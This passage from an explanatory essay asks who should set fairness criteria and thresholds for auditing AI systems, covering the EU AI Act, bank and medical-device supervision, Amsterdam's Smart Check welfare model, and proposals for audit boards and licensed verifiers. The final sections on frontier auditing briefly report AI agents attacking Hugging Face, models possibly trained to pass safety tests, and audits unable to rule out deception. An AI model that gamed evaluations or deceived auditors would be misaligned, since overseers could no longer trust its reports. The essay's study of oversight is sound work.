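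Article 41 allows the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, including a standard that does too little to protect fundamental rights. Following these specifications would give developers the same presumption of conformity as following the bodies' standards would. The Commission answers to an elected parliament, so it has a better claim than a private committee to decide what counts as discrimination, although it would probably have to consult many of the same experts.

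So far this power has served mainly as a threat. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, despite its concern about the delays, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. In the meantime it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, but guidance does not create a presumption of conformity.

The Ombudsman had opened her inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which asked for public disclosure of the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes. The organisation suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude AI developers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That may be true, but it doesn't address the request for disclosure, because consultants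 could name their clients and still take part.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote back that important issues remained. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations are not binding.

### Medical devices and banks

In some industries, existing regulators share the work. AI that is a medical device, or part of one, counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment. This would probably include software like Epic's sepsis alarm. The assessor, called a notified body, is often a private company, and a national authority must approve it to certify products. It checks whether the AI meets the Act's requirements as part of its assessment of the whole device.

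This is closer to an independent audit than anything the Act requires of a recruitment tool, though the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Without a harmonised standard on accuracy, the notified body also has to decide how accurate a sepsis alarm must be, and another body might decide differently.

The omnibus may move more of these decisions out of the AI Act. It lets the Commission limit the Act's duties for a type of product if the law for that industry protects people equally well. For machinery, the Commission will write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026).

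Banks may assess their own credit scoring models. The Act lets them meet most of its quality management duties by following existing banking rules on internal governance, and it normally makes financial supervisors responsible for enforcement. These supervisors have long checked whether models predict default, because bad predictions can make a bank fail, but they have had less reason to check who gets turned down. The Upstart audit showed that the two concerns can conflict, and a supervisor whose main job is to keep banks solvent might well side with the lender.

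## Arguments for each claimant and proposals for sharing the decision

Bank supervisors, like some other claimants, have expertise but also a reason to favour one side. Those who know most about a system or its purpose often have the most at stake, while outsiders lack knowledge, access or authority. Several proposals therefore divide the choice of criteria among several bodies, and other industries provide some evidence on how well that works.

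### Professions, police forces and lenders

Institutions that already do the work know what it is for and what each kind of mistake costs. Nobody can choose a sensible threshold without that knowledge. Suppose a missed case does r times as much harm as a false alarm, and a person has a probability p of being a true case. Ignoring the person has an expected cost of p × r, and flagging them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is the better choice when

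p > 1/(1 + r)

Chouldechova cited estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is anywhere from 2.6 to 15 or more times as bad as flagging someone who doesn't. At a ratio of 2.6, a court should flag anyone with more than a 28 per cent chance of reoffending, and at 15, anyone above about 6 per cent. An auditor can't work out the ratio from a system's error rates, and someone who has seen the results of both mistakes can estimate it better than a statistician can.

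Institutions notice some harms more than others. British police chiefs heard from their own forces about lost leads within weeks of raising the face recognition threshold, but nobody was counting the people questioned because of a false match. An institution may also protect its members' work, as Utah's medical board had reason to do.

Excluding these institutions would still be a mistake. Utah's AI office tightened its rules on blood thinners only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticised its drug list. A better response to the institutions' self-interest is to make them publish their estimate of each cost and let others add any that are missing.

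### Developers

Developers know how their systems work and can retest them after every update, while outside tests can take years, as they did for Epic's second sepsis model.

But a developer that sets its own criterion can mislead people even if its numbers are accurate. Epic's figures were correct under its own definition of sepsis. Hiring an outside firm doesn't necessarily help. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two audits of hiring software. The vendor Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue limited its audit to the documents for one of its assessments and controlled how the results reached the public.

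Developers can argue that they should run the tests even if somebody else chooses the criteria. That is reasonable as long as outsiders can also run tests the developer does not expect. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the higher emissions in normal driving by measuring them on the road.

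### Technical auditors

Technical auditors know which conclusions a number can support. In New York, for example, researchers showed how much the published impact ratios could change because of missing data. This skill gives auditors a strong claim to judge measurements, but no mandate to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

Auditors' independence is also doubtful when the audited company pays them. Raji and colleagues reviewed evidence from other industries. Car owners avoid emissions testing stations that fail their vehicles, and stations that offer more paid services pass more cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before.

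AI companies face the same problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies can also pay evaluators in kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

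A two-year trial that Raji and colleagues cite shows that changing who pays can help. Economists worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

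This is unusually good evidence, but it concerns only whether auditors measure honestly against a pollution limit the government had already set. An equally independent auditor of a hiring tool would often find that nobody had set a comparable standard.

### Can anyone choose a metric without choosing a value?

Choosing a metric involves value judgments, so auditors cannot do it and leave the values to someone with a mandate. *Measurement and Fairness*, a 2021 paper by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, examines this problem using ideas from the social sciences. Many of the qualities that AI systems are said to measure, such as creditworthiness or risk to the community, are constructs, meaning nobody can observe them directly. Developers infer them from what they can observe, such as missed payments or arrests. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting number measures the intended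 quality.

Jacobs and Wallach set out several ways to test this. Suppose an auditor of a hiring tool uses managers' ratings to measure how good employees are at their jobs:

- Content validity concerns coverage. Ratings would fall short if they ignored part of the job, such as training new colleagues.
- Convergent validity concerns agreement with other measures of the same quality, such as sales figures or a skills test.
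- Discriminant validity concerns contamination. Ratings would do badly if they mostly reflected how well the manager liked the employee.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure, and whether those effects are acceptable.

Such tests can expose a bad metric even if disputes about fairness remain unsettled. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, so cost was a poor metric by their own standard.

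Fairness is harder to test because people disagree about what it includes. ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated their figures competently, and no validity test could have shown that one of them had measured the "real" fairness. To test content validity, an auditor must first define what the quality covers, and any definition of fairness is already a moral position. Consequential validity depends on values even more directly, because somebody has to judge whether the consequences are good.

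The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that scientists never have complete proof, so they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Britain's National Physical Laboratory faced this choice when it treated differences that were not statistically significant as equitable. A stricter significance test makes a laboratory less likely to report bias where there is none, but more likely to miss real bias.

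Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Auditors can often do this. The same laboratory published false match rates at five thresholds, so readers with different values could reach different verdicts. But it still had to choose which groups to compare and which errors to count. Auditors can rule out some metrics and show what follows from others, but they cannot measure without making some value judgements, and they have even less basis for setting the pass mark alone.

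### Legislatures and regulators

Legislatures have the best claim to settle disputes about values, because voters can remove their members. They can also bind companies that would not adopt a criterion voluntarily. New York City's impact ratio, for example, is crude, but it applies to every employer the law covers.

Legislatures and regulators are slow, however, and a new government can undo their work. The US government has dropped disparate impact from its lending rules, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. Regulators also lack staff. Raji and colleagues note that a 2022 bill in Congress would have added 75 staff to the Federal Trade Commission to help it oversee automated decisions across the economy.

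Public bodies can miss a problem. The US standards institute, NIST, had tested face recognition software for years before it measured differences between racial groups in 2019. By then, *Gender Shades*, an audit by outside researchers, had found that commercial face analysis software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

Defenders of elected control can answer that a criterion should change when voters choose a government with different priorities. This argument is persuasive for a question such as how much profit lenders should give up for a fairer model, but less so when a tool harms a small minority, because a government can ignore that group and still win elections. Courts exist partly to protect such groups, yet in *Loomis* and *Ewert* they avoided choosing a metric.

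### Affected people and Amsterdam's Smart Check

People subject to an AI system's decisions know how its mistakes affect them and have no commercial reason to downplay those mistakes. Amsterdam consulted such people about Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. The city had good intentions and took unusual care, so the case is a fair test of what consultation can achieve.

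City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality and gender. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The reference answer was a caseworker's judgment of whether an application deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this judgment was partly subjective.

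Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and had the city run tests on the underlying data. These are the results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
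| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second measure as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

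The choice between the third and fourth rows also matters. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, but 70 per cent more likely by the false positive rate in the last row. The gap is wider because 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these figures needed investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones, so a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

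The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This nearly equalised the false positive shares of the two groups, but it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the measure in the second row. Full-time parents, whom the city had not considered, also fared worse relative to everyone else.

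### What the participants' council could change

In late 2021 the city presented the project to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop it. The council argued that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers did not stop the project, but according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they removed potentially discriminatory variables in response.

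Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the welfare AI system. The elected city council learned of the live trial only in the month it was due to start.

The trial ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

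The city gives a more favourable account, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its version is easier to check, although it acknowledges that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. One likely reason for the excess flags is that more than half of the applications in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

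In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the trial because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said that body had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

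The case shows the limits of consultation. The council influenced which variables the model used, but its main objection was that the city should not profile applicants at all for so little fraud. Meeting a fairness metric could not resolve that objection, because even a model that treated all applicants equally would still have profiled them. Only the official and the elected councillors could stop the project, and they did so after it had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

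The council's fifteen members cannot represent all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and other residents have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, thought the council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to support the project. But officials may be poor substitutes for recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

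A veto for affected people would give one group power over a service that others pay for. A more modest rule would have required the elected council to vote before the live trial and to answer the Participation Council's objections in public.

### Separate bodies in financial auditing

Many proposals for AI borrow from financial auditing, in which different bodies write the rules, check the accounts and supervise the checkers. In the United States the work is divided as follows:

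| Task | Who does it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Write accounting rules | Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress |
| Prepare the accounts | The company | The auditor can refuse to endorse them |
| Check the accounts | An audit firm the company pays | The oversight board can discipline it |
| Set audit rules and inspect audit firms | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | SEC, Congress |

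Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors open to PCAOB inspection did better work than auditors in countries that kept the inspectors out. The result is encouraging, though auditors in those countries may differ in other ways.

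Separate bodies still face political pressure. In 1994 the FASB wanted companies to count stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the plan, and the FASB backed down, not requiring the change until 2004. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the final law left this out.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Investors disagree about accounting rules, but they mostly want an accurate picture of the company, and they can sell their shares if they dislike what they see. An employer and a rejected applicant may want opposite criteria for a hiring tool, and the applicant cannot opt out. A body that chose fairness measures for hiring tools would therefore need a stronger public mandate than the FASB has.

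### Oversight boards for AI audits

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, housed in a public agency or set up as a separate public-interest body. The board would decide the expected scope and standards of audits. It could also discipline auditors and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay the auditor. The board could thus overrule an auditor, but someone else would have to make the developer fix its system.

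They would take many of the value judgements from existing law. An auditor would test whether a housing advertisement system breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than testing it for "bias". Legislators would thus choose the quality to be tested, and the auditor would have a narrower job. This approach works less well where the law specifies a quality but no number, as Upstart's monitor discovered. The board would then have to choose the number or let each auditor do so.

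They also suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, modelled on the one for drug side effects, which would help regulators decide what to audit. Complaints have proved useful in nursing home inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods tend to complain less about local problems, so a system that relied on complaints alone could miss the people most at risk.

In their 2024 paper *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, David Manheim and colleagues put more emphasis on keeping standards current. They argue that publishing ever more audit standards can do harm, because the standards conflict, companies ignore them and changes in the technology make them outdated. They want a permanent board to develop and revise audit methods, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and accounting govern their standards. The board would involve the public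 and examine how companies develop AI as well as the finished product.

A permanent board could correct gaps like those in the DNA software standard, but a permanent board also produced that standard. Permanence helps only if someone outside the industry can reject a weak standard. Faster revisions also make it harder for legislators to notice when a technical update changes how much harm is acceptable.

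### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find the best methods. The government would therefore choose the quality to be measured and the pass mark, while the private regulator chose the tests. The regulator could overrule the company, and the government could revoke the regulator's licence.

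The weakness of this proposal is that companies would prefer the most lenient regulator, as car owners prefer lenient testing stations. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure results and punish private regulators that fall short. That is plausible for frequent, visible harms such as car accidents, but it is much harder when people rejected by a hiring tool never learn why, or when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

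Private assessment can go wrong, as it did with European medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a private German assessor with official status, approved the quality system of the French company PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. France's public regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such assessors had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test the products. An EU regulation adopted that year made unannounced inspections compulsory.

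In September 2026 California adopted part of the licensing idea through two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies as a verifier and can suspend them. From January 2029, unregistered auditors may not audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

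An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards. Legislators removed the commission in August, along with the state's power to set minimum standards, according to a letter from the software industry association BSA, which opposed the bill. They also made clear that developers need not hire a verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in which working groups will help identify standards. California will therefore license the people who check AI systems without having decided what the systems must achieve, although Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on the government doing both.

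Illinois went further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits of large developers of the most capable AI models. But Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the same law has developers write their own safety frameworks. Auditors may therefore end up checking whether companies kept commitments they chose themselves. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

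### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors of the most advanced AI companies examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could choose their own metrics.

The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the necessary methods do not exist yet. The levels would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, though even a highly reliable finding could be based on an undemanding criterion.

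Under the proposal, auditors would judge a company against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Companies would therefore have a large say in the criteria where there is little regulation. A body modelled on the PCAOB would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could revoke auditors' accreditation. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Insurance and government purchasing are meant to encourage companies to take part, but a company that needed neither insurance nor government contracts could more easily ignore a bad result.

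Auditing also faces a scientific obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the evidence on whether humans might lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and developers may have trained their models, intentionally or not, to do well on the existing tests. Financial auditors could build on centuries of bookkeeping, but auditors of this risk would have to help invent the metric they use to judge companies, so it is especially important that they publish their reasoning.

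METR has already reviewed one developer's case for its own safety. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they found the report inadequate to rule out misalignment confidently. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Under later terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written under those terms,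 concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement, but Anthropic had set the threshold and METR had no power to enforce it.
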